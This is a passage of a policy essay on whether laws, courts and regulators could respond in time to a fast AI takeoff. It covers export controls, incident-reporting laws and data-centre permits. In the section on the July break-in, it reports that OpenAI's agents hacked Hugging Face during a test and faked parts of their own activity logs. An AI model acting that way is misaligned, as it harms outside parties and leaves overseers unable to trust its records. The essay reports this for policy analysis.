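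The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. From 12 to 26 June, Anthropic needed a licence before its foreign researchers could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, unless they were US permanent residents. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick's second letter let foreign staff use Mythos 5 again but did not address Fable 5. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a restriction might keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

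The letter did not bar Anthropic's American staff from using the models. Lutnick's order also covered any "transfer (in-country)", which the export regulations define as a change of user or use within a foreign country, not a transfer inside the United States.

Anthropic said it had removed access for "all users" but did not say whether that included its American researchers. During those two weeks the company trained a new filter for Fable 5 and measured how often the filter worked, so some of those researchers probably kept running the model. They could legally have used it for AI research as well.

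The letter also didn't stop Anthropic from training new models. It covered only the two models that Lutnick named, so the company's others stayed available to everyone. If a developer had a better model that the government didn't know about, officials couldn't name it in a letter. They could try to draft a letter broad enough to cover future models, but its main effect on research would still be to exclude foreign staff. That would hurt a leading developer badly today, but it would matter less during a takeoff, when AI systems would be doing most of the research.

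The August framework might go further and limit a developer's internal use of its own models. Axios reported that month that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models" and the developer would have to keep detailed logs of who used them. The reported wording does not specify whose employees, but Nolan takes it to mean the developer's own. If that is right, a review could slow internal use for up to 30 days. With AI progress at three times its recent pace, that is equivalent to about three months at the recent pace. It is also unclear whether AI agents already working inside the company would have to stop.

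Even on Nolan's reading, the framework has a large gap. A developer submits a model when it plans to release it, and officials have asked for versions as close to launch as possible. A company that keeps its best model for its own research may not plan a release. It can also decline the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes gaps in coverage if major developers don't take part.

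The order's test for which models to cover is also about hacking. A model could be extremely useful for AI research without crossing a threshold for cyberattacks, although models good at one kind of programming are often good at the other. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing for four risks, including automated research that could speed up the other three, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The executive order did not require any such testing.

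In late September, six developers signed a further agreement with the White House that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. That could help officials learn about internal use, but Duball describes the approach as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but the agreement itself imposes no penalty.

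A fast order could still slow a takeoff indirectly, because a developer that loses its customers loses revenue it may need to pay for chips. Losing eighteen days of revenue would not hurt a rich company much, but losing six months of it might. Officials could also threaten to shut down a developer's products unless it paused internal research, even if the law did not let them order the pause directly. This threat would work best on a company that still needed income from its products.

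### The price of speed

Lutnick could act quickly partly because he did not have to explain himself. His letter gave no basis for the restrictions. Amazon, whose findings prompted the decision, invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, but also competes with it in AI. Amazon's report may have been sincere and even correct, but the government took two models away from users worldwide without publishing any independent check of its findings. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members from both parties asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether Commerce had tested all the models against one standard.

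The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he applied the licence requirement to every foreigner in the world. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although users of Fable 5 only send it questions and get answers, and never receive the model. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, advising that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

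The government would have a better argument about foreign employees with access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. It could also argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training on the answers. Rozenshtein found the government's legal theory at least plausible.

Legion's lawsuit raised several of these objections, including one based on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency actions of great economic or political importance. The government lifted the controls a week later, and Rasser still described the law as unsettled in late July. A weak legal basis matters less for an order that lasts 18 days than for one that must last for the rest of a takeoff window. Officials who expected to lose in court could still keep an order in force for a few weeks, but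 the developer would also know that the order was likely to be struck down.

The same freedom to act without giving reasons lets officials use the power against companies they dislike. The Department of War had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves that Lutnick acted out of spite, and he lifted the controls within three weeks. But an outsider could not tell an honest emergency order from a punishment, because both would be short letters with no evidence attached.

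The power to grant exceptions is just as open to abuse. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that when Lutnick restored access for approved organisations, he kept the right to change the list "at any time". The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. In a takeoff, officials could restrict one developer but not its closest rival, which would help the rival pull ahead without making anyone safer.

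Rasser thinks Congress could remove much of this arbitrariness without giving up much speed. He proposes an independent agency that would check an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary restriction, with written findings due within 30 days and review by a court. The agency would already have tested the model before its release, so it would only have to verify the new claim. For a model that a developer used only internally, the agency might have no earlier tests, and 72 hours would probably be too short. Where it did have them, the wait would do little harm even in a fast takeoff. At nine times the recent pace, AI would advance as much in three days as it used to in about four weeks.

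## Duties and powers written into law in advance

Rasser's proposed agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours, but only after someone made it. Outsiders can't test a model that a developer keeps for its own research, so in a takeoff officials would depend mostly on what the law requires the developer to tell them.

### What developers have to report

California, New York and the EU require reports from the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53 is already in force. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, takes effect in January, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

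Both state laws cover a "frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has started to. The heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The two legislatures also adopted the same definition of a "critical safety incident", as a comparison of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. It covers four kinds of event:

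- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

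The EU's AI Act has a looser deadline. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, such as deaths or major damage to infrastructure, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets the deadline at 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | an office in the Department of Financial Services | the European Commission's AI Office |
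| Deadline for an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | "without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | no separate deadline |
| Internal use | summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | the same | largely outside the act if the model is not on the EU market |

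A takeoff alone would not count as an incident under any of these laws. If research inside a company suddenly became nine times as fast, but nobody was hurt and no model deceived its developer, the company would not have to report it within 15 days or 72 hours.

Officials in California and New York might learn of a takeoff from the summaries on internal use. But a takeoff that began just after one summary could run for three months before the next was due. At three times the recent pace, AI would make nine months' worth of progress in that time. A developer in California can also choose another "reasonable" schedule by writing to the state, whereas in New York the office has to agree to it. Neither law specifies what an assessment must measure, so a developer could describe the chance of a model escaping and leave out how much of the company's research AI now does.

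The official who reads a summary may also have trouble passing it on. California's emergency office can send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, legislators or the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention internal-use summaries. New York's act lets officials share both incident reports and summaries, but it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It wouldn't apply to a model that a company trained in Texas and used only in San Francisco.

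The EU could get a different, earlier warning. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model crossing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. But the rules are for models that go on the EU market, and the act's preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. A developer that never planned to sell its best research model in Europe would have a good argument that it need not notify the Commission.

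Employees might be the fastest source of information. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. They can do that the same day they notice it. An engineer who only sees that research has sped up must rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

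### The July break-in as a test of noticing

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first serious test of these arrangements. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report. The later ones come from the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

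| Date in 2026 | Days since the start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | 0 | the agents' activity begins |
| 11–13 July | 3–5 | they break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | 8 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | 11 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | 12 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | 13 | OpenAI tells the public |
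| 10 August | 33 | a California legislative committee questions state officials |
| September | about 2 months | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 2 October | 86 | news of the attorney general's subpoena appears |
| 16 November | 131 | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, KQED reported. Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. So the authorities heard about the break-in from the victim, and learned whose agents were responsible five days later.

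SB 53 played no part in this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The reporting category that came closest to applying was deception of the developer, because METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This happened during a test, but the act excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. An official who thought the episode had materially increased catastrophic risk could have decided that the act did require a report. New York's definition is identical, so its 72-hour deadline would have helped only if officials there had read the definition more broadly.

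The deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe that one has happened. OpenAI took 11 days to notice this incident and then told the public within two days, so even a one-hour deadline would have saved little time.

In August, OpenAI asked California to fill part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and that one expert thought the extra cost might hold back smaller competitors. OpenAI may well benefit from that, but a monitoring duty would address the 11 days, which a shorter reporting deadline would not.

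Detection went fairly well by the standards of a takeoff, since another company caught the agents and said so publicly. Officials were slower, with California suing 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. If AI were advancing three times as fast as it has recently, those 118 days would have brought almost a year's worth of progress at the recent pace.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have been working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI since the autumn of 2026, and they can notice things that no report would reveal. The best example is METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which officials would need to know at the start of a takeoff. But the public saw little of the evidence, and METR needed eleven weeks to produce the estimate. At three times the recent pace, AI would make as much progress during an assessment that long as it recently made in more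 than seven months.

OpenAI set narrower terms for the inquiry into the July break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. They could therefore publish a detailed account of what the agents did, but not of what OpenAI knew beforehand.

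The evaluators had access because the companies allowed it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but does not require them to hire any. California has since enacted two laws that could make independent checks easier to require. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

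An evaluator who reported to a regulator without needing the company's permission would reduce the time it takes to notice a problem more than any change to the deadlines would. The regulator would still need the power to act on what it learned.

### How a standing power shortens the lag

A standing power needs a trigger, an official who decides whether the trigger has occurred, an action the official can or must take, and a later review. Banking offers a well-tested example. Under a 1991 law, if a US bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets or less, its regulator normally has 90 days to have a receiver or conservator take it over. Congress decided in 1991 how to handle banks this weak, so the regulator doesn't need its approval each time.

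For AI, such a law could cut the time needed to decide from months or years to however long an official takes to check the facts. It could also shorten a court challenge. A developer could still argue that the trigger had not occurred or that the law was unconstitutional, but would find it harder to argue that Congress had never given the agency the power, which was a strong argument against the June letter. The law could also require developers to practise shutdowns, because a company that has tested its procedure can obey an order much faster than one whose engineers still have to work out what depends on the model.

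SB 53 already contains a weak version of this. A large developer must publish a framework stating which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own rules. The triggers that companies set for themselves can cover internal use of a model. After a forthcoming model called Astra crossed a critical threshold for hacking, OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on the model until it could improve security.

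But the company sets the trigger and can change it. After a change, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons, which may be long enough to finish the work that the old version would have stopped. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Either fine would do little to deter a developer that expected a decisive strategic advantage.

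The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. A panel of independent scientists can prompt it to act by issuing a formal alert. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can skip this in an emergency. These powers could work well against a model on sale in Europe, but they would do much less about one that an American company used only for its own research in the United States.

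### The powers proposed in late 2026

California is considering the broadest powers. Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and the state published the resulting recommendations two months later. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and companies would need verified procedures for carrying out the order. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as after release. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

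This is the only proposal aimed directly at the process that would drive a takeoff, but it is still a set of recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Under California's usual timetable, a law passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, unless legislators voted to bring it into force immediately.

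A narrower Senate bill is under negotiation among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays a Reuters report. Developers would have a duty to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators had not published the text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

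A power to block releases would have covered the dispute over Fable 5, and would have given Anthropic a clearer route to court than it had in June. It would do little about internal use, and might even encourage it, because a developer that couldn't sell its best model could still use it for research. The draft would also override state AI laws. If that included SB 53's reporting duties, and Congress did not replace them, federal officials would gain the power to block releases, but state officials would lose one of their few ways of finding out when that power was needed.

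Two other proposals could reach further, depending on their final wording. The summary of the revised FRONTIER Act includes corrective orders, which tell a developer to fix a specific problem. In principle, such an order could address research inside the company without taking a product away from its customers. The outline of the SAFE AI Act includes an emergency authority. For both, the most important details in a takeoff are whether officials can act on internal use, how much evidence they need, and whether an order stays in force while the developer sues. If a developer could suspend a corrective order by filing an appeal, it would not have to comply until the appeal was decided.

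Using any of these powers also requires competent staff. IFP, a think tank, wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It also wants the centre to advise senior officials directly and write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI. Without staff who can evaluate a technical claim within days, officials with the power to act within hours would have to either act without knowing whether the claim was true or not act at all.

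### The case against early rules

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), Dickinson, a law professor, and Frazier, an AI law fellow, argue that legislators should mostly wait, because those who act quickly on a new technology usually get the details wrong and the mistakes last. Companies organise themselves around a statute, a compliance industry grows up that wants to keep it, and rules made for large markets spread elsewhere. Dickinson and Frazier's best example is a 1975 California rule on the flammability of furniture. Manufacturers across the country met it by adding flame retardants that turned out to be potentially toxic, and the state did not drop the test behind the rule until 2013.

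They make a similar complaint about AI laws that apply above a fixed amount of computing power. Legislators meant these laws to cover a few exceptional models, but ordinary models will exceed the threshold as training runs grow. They also warn that if a government demands audits and reports without paying for people who can understand them, it will get only the appearance of oversight.

Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. Judges already decide whether a product was defective or a company was careless, and they can apply the same questions to AI without guessing what it will look like in five years. Dickinson and Frazier respond to the objection that courts are slow by arguing that moving slowly can be better than locking in a mistake.

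This argument is good for most uses of AI. If a chatbot libels someone, a court can award damages and the next company learns from the case. The argument is much weaker for a fast takeoff, because it assumes that people can wait for harm, learn from it and still be able to respond. A federal case takes almost three years to reach trial. If a takeoff leaves only nine months to respond, waiting also locks in a mistake.

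The July break-in partly supports each side. Within a year of SB 53's passage, it was clear that the drafters had got the details wrong, as Dickinson and Frazier would have predicted. But their rule covered too little, and the critics mainly worry about rules that cover too much. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress at the time and had a political incentive to say so, but SB 1047 did require outside audits and a way to shut models down, and the state is now trying to add both.

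Dickinson and Frazier themselves offer some of the best answers to the objection. They suggest that legislators who must act include a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless renewed, and a required review of whether the law worked. They also suggest a sunrise clause, which keeps a law dormant until certain conditions exist, such as an agency with enough expertise to enforce it. A legislature could use a sunrise clause as a takeoff trigger, passing a power now that would stay dormant until AI research reached a specified stage. A mistaken forecast would then leave developers with few new burdens. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators have the patience to write laws like this.

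Thresholds can also be left open to change. New York's act lets its AI office add reporting requirements by regulation, and agencies there can adopt temporary emergency rules that take effect on filing. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of covered models and developers every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. The review also leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed in July.

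Another reply is to require information before restricting anything. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to do this, since it lets companies design their own safety practices while the government collects evidence for later laws. A mistaken reporting rule does less harm than a mistaken ban, because it wastes some staff time but doesn't risk destroying a product. But collecting evidence first only helps if the reports include the right information and legislators have time to pass the later law. *Trust but Verify* lists recursive self-improvement among the problems that California still has to address.

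### Whether anyone can define the trigger

The bank rule has a clear trigger because regulators had seen hundreds of banks fail and knew what the accounts looked like beforehand. US stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall 7% in a day, and they too adopted the first version of their rule after a failure, the crash of 1987. Nobody has seen a takeoff, so legislators have to choose a trigger from theory and a few early measurements.

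Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, and existing laws use it. It is a reasonable way to choose which companies to watch, but it can't show when a takeoff has started, because every leading developer is already above the threshold of 10^26 operations and a software intelligence explosion needs no extra chips. Better software would also let a newcomer train an equally capable model with less computing power, perhaps a tenth as much for each year's worth of progress, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the threshold.

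California's phrase "without human input" comes closer to the concern, but a company could avoid it too easily. A developer could stay outside the definition by having one employee approve each new design while AI did practically everything else. In the summer of 2026, AI led 26% of Anthropic's research, but none of the research was fully autonomous. A better trigger would be the share of research that AI leads, although the company's own staff and models currently produce that number.

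The most direct trigger would be the pace of progress, but measurements are not yet good enough to support a strict threshold. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If a law allowed a shutdown at three times the earlier pace, the developer's lawyers could use that range to argue that the threshold had not been met, while the government's lawyers could argue that it might have been. A developer that knew which benchmarks counted could also avoid testing its best model on them.

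Imprecise measurements are good enough for a trigger that only requires a company to provide more information. For example, a law could require weekly reports and access for a government evaluator once AI leads half of a developer's research, or once an outside estimate of the research pace passes two and a half times the old rate. Officials would then learn about a real alarm within a week instead of three months, and a false one would take up some engineers' time.

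No single number is likely to be a reliable basis for an order to stop research, so somebody will have to use judgement. That creates the same danger as the June letter, in which one official acted without publishing any evidence. A legislature could limit the danger by making the first order very short. For example, it could let an official pause a specific training run for seven days on reasonable suspicion, and extend the pause only by publishing findings that a judge could review. Even at nine times the recent pace, AI would advance in those seven days by about as much as it used to in two months.

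## Whether law would arrive in time

A seven-day pause would be shorter than any takeoff in the forecasts, but most legal acts take much longer. The table compares how long they took with how much progress AI would make in that time. At the recent pace, progress equals the time elapsed, so one column shows both.

| Legal act | Elapsed time, and progress at the recent pace | Progress at three times the pace | Progress at nine times the pace | Outlasts a takeoff of |
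|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter (Fable 5, from release to shutdown) | 3 days | 9 days | 4 weeks | – |
| Preliminary injunction (Anthropic, San Francisco) | 27 days | 2.7 months | 8 months | – |
| Final judgment without a trial (same case) | 6 months | 18 months | 4.5 years | four months |
| Rulemaking (Cato Institute's median) | 13 months | 3.3 years | 10 years | four months, one year |
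| Federal statute (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | 23 months | 6 years | 17 years | four months, one year |
| Final judgment after a trial (federal median) | 33 months | 8 years | 25 years | four months, one year |
| EU AI Act (duties for general-purpose models) | 4 years 3 months | 13 years | 38 years | four months, one year |

The president issued a directive against Anthropic in February 2026, and the injunction came 27 days later. In that time, AI advancing at three times its recent pace would make as much progress as it recently made in about 2.7 months. At nine times the recent pace, it would make 8 months' worth.

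The largest figures in the nine-times column are unrealistic. Davidson and Houlden's highest ceiling on software progress is about 16 years' worth, and at the nine-times pace, software would reach that ceiling before websites had to comply with the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

The table also understates how long the slower acts take. The three days for the export-control letter include the time it took to notice the problem, but the figures for statutes and trials start only when a legislator introduces a bill or somebody sues. Only two of the acts fit inside a four-month takeoff, and one of them, the injunction, is more likely to help a developer than to restrain one, because a developer suing the government has an easier test to meet.

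### Takeoffs of four months, one year and five years

On the optimistic assumption that an act can still make a difference at any point during the takeoff, it arrives in time if it takes effect before the takeoff ends.

In a four-month takeoff, the Commerce Department could still send an is-informed letter in the last week. A court could grant an injunction as quickly as in Anthropic's case if the dispute began by the start of the fourth month. Congress passed the CARES Act eight weeks after the government declared a public health emergency, so an emergency statute is possible if the government recognises the emergency in the first two months. An agency could then issue rules within days by skipping public comment. Ordinary legislation or rulemaking that began after the takeoff started would come too late, and so would a final judgment like the one in San Francisco.

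But officials could be unaware of the takeoff for most of the four months. If they learned of it only from California's quarterly summaries on internal use, they might have about a month left. A statute that took eight weeks would then come too late, and an injunction that took 27 days would come with only a few days to spare.

A one-year takeoff would leave time for a judgment like the one in San Francisco if the dispute started in the first half of the year. A state might also pass a statute in time, since Connecticut's legislature passed its AI bill about two months after the committee hearing. But on California's ordinary timetable, a law like SB 53 would take effect just as the takeoff ended, unless legislators voted to bring it into force at once. Congress would need a bill as popular as the second TAKE IT DOWN bill, which was signed four months after it was introduced, and would have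 to omit the year that bill gave websites to prepare.

A new rule might arrive just in time or slightly too late. Reviews and waiting periods alone can take ten months for a major rule, so to finish within a year of the start of the takeoff, the agency would have to begin in the first two months. Nearly half of the rules in the Cato Institute's sample took less than a year, but an AI rule that industry fought would probably take longer.

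A rule that met the deadline might still be out of date. If AI advanced at three times its recent pace, it would make a year's worth of progress during the four months of public comment and waiting. By then, developers would have replaced the models the agency wrote its proposal about.

Nearly everything in the table would fit into a five-year takeoff, though a takeoff that long is too slow to count as fast. If Congress took 11 months to pass a statute, as it did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an agency took 13 months to write a rule, and a court took six months to uphold it, the rule would be secure after two and a half years. If AI progress was accelerating, most of that progress would still be to come. But if the agency took four years, the average in GAO's sample, the process would finish five months after the takeoff ended. The EU's duties for general-purpose models would arrive in time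 if the Commission proposed them in the first nine months, but its main high-risk duties would arrive too late because they would take six years and seven months.

### The argument that law is irrelevant

The case for treating law as irrelevant to a fast takeoff is that almost any normal legislative or regulatory process that begins after the takeoff starts will finish too late. The exceptions require early warning, and Congress would have to agree within weeks to restrain some of the richest companies in the country.

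Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought consider institutions more broadly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They imagine a sped-up century in which the Second World War lasts about seven months and thirty newly independent countries have to write constitutions within a single year. They doubt that people would make the same choices under such pressure. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban Missile Crisis, thought that if the Americans had had only 24 hours to decide, their response would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

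MacAskill and Moorhouse also give an example of a rigid schedule. American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that this may be because the Food and Drug Administration has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. At three times the recent pace, AI would make as much progress in those 15 days as it recently made in more than six weeks.

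A legislature could abolish a 15-day notice period, but it can't make people read faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse still see a role for law. They think some measures, such as agreements to share power after AI surpasses people, are feasible only if work on them starts before an intelligence explosion. They also want governments to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI.

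The argument that law would be irrelevant is a good reason not to wait for a takeoff before starting to legislate. It is much weaker against law in general, because a takeoff wouldn't suspend the laws already in force. California sued OpenAI over the July break-in without waiting for Congress, and the Commerce Department used a 2018 act to restrict models that did not exist when Congress passed it. Rules written specifically for AI could go further if they were already in place.

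A fast presidential order can also give Congress time to legislate. In 1933, for example, Roosevelt closed the banks, and Congress approved the closure afterward in the Emergency Banking Act. If a president could pause research at the leading AI developers for a month, the developers would make much less progress while Congress worked on a law. Pausing only one developer would mostly help its rivals. No existing power clearly allows a president to pause domestic research, so this approach depends on Congress granting that power first.

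Companies also adjust to rules that don't yet bind them, as OpenAI did when it delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But a company that expects a restriction may rush to finish before it takes effect, and a developer that expects a decisive strategic advantage has little reason to prepare for later penalties. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, removed equipment after one threat of a lawsuit but installed more after the next.

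### Permits and the xAI turbines

A data centre uses a great deal of electricity, and its developer usually needs permits for both the building and the power supply. Air-pollution law applies to a power plant whether its electricity runs a public chatbot or secret research. The law could therefore affect internal use of AI, which the June letter to Anthropic mostly left alone.

xAI announced its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines there without air permits, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. SELC is the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents xAI's opponents in court. It photographed the site from the air in April 2025 and counted 35 turbines, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. In June it threatened to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and xAI removed the turbines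 that had no permit.

Enforcement appears to have succeeded, about a year late, but similar machines started appearing in Southaven, Mississippi, at around the same time, according to an SELC attorney quoted in Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Southaven is just across the state line from Colossus 2, the newer data centre where xAI trains its Grok models. xAI brought in its own power because the local grid couldn't supply enough soon enough.

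Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines would need no permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP's lawyers disputed that the turbines were mobile, pointing out that each was over 100 feet long and weighed 200,000 pounds (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas*, 2026).

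| Date | Enforcement | Turbines in Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | none, since the state considers the turbines exempt | xAI installs the first |
| January 2026 | the federal Environmental Protection Agency says temporary turbines may need permits | 27 |
| May 2026 | the NAACP, which sued in April, asks for a preliminary injunction | 46 |
| June 2026 | the US Justice Department asks the court to end the lawsuit | 60 |
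| July 2026 | the state agrees a timetable for removing the turbines | 69 |
| October 2026 | a judge rules that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources | the timetable lets 42 stay into 2027 |

Construction moved faster than enforcement. The number of turbines rose from 27 to 69 in about six months, while the NAACP prepared and then pursued its lawsuit. By July the plant could produce about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes. The timetable for removing the temporary turbines runs until July 2027, as xAI brings permanent replacements online.

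The first public sign of the turbines came in November 2025, when neighbours complained about the noise. Procedure then accounted for part of the delay. The NAACP gave formal notice in February, a step that The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) describes as required, and filed its complaint 60 days later. If AI progressed at three times the recent pace, those 60 days would bring as much progress as six months do now.

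On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown refused to let the Justice Department end the case, and on 30 October she rejected xAI's attempt to have it dismissed. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. Almost six months passed between the request for a preliminary injunction and the ruling that the lawsuit could go ahead. By contrast, Anthropic got its injunction 17 days after suing.

The possible penalties are small compared with what customers pay for the computing power. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports a maximum of $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 69 turbines, the total would be about $8.6 million a day. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for computing power at Colossus 1 and 2.

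State officials' decisions explain more of what happened than slow courts do. Mississippi's governor called the project the largest private investment in the state's history, and state officials generally read the law in the company's favour. They approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines eight weeks after xAI applied, although every speaker at the public hearing opposed it. A state board upheld the permit in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). xAI did rely on what its regulator had told it. Judge Brown accepted that the regulator had given that advice but held that its opinion did not bind her. If the regulator had demanded permits in July 2025, it could have raised the issue before xAI installed any turbines.

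The dispute does suggest that permits could be a strong constraint if officials wanted to use them. The Justice Department argued that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security. ESG Dive quotes a Pentagon official as warning that without the data centre xAI would "lose capacity to train and develop future, improved versions of Grok". An order to shut down the turbines could have restricted AI training without any law about AI. That would be a crude method, because Anthropic rents computing power from the same data centres and might lose some of it through no fault of its own.

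Governments can also stop new construction quickly. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause on new large data centres. Maine's legislature had passed an 18-month moratorium that spring, but the governor vetoed it. At least 15 states have considered restrictions or pauses, and about half of those proposals have failed, according to Scientific American.

A pause on new data centres would limit how many chips a developer has when a software intelligence explosion begins. It would do little after that, because such an explosion by definition needs no more chips. To slow a takeoff already under way, officials would have to cut power to running data centres. They could do that quickly if a power plant clearly lacked a permit it needed, but Southaven shows how long a company can argue about whether it needs one.

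### Slowness as time to learn

People who reject a fast takeoff read the table differently. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform the economy, a statute that takes two years, or even six, is not late. The delay can also improve the statute. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT came out, so negotiators could add rules for general-purpose models without starting again.

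The turbine disputes also offer some support for this view. The NAACP formally threatened to sue a year after the data centre was announced in Memphis, but only about six months after the first turbines in Southaven. The Environmental Protection Agency had also given its view by then, so the plaintiffs had a better argument the second time. If a third site follows, plaintiffs will have Judge Brown's ruling from the start.

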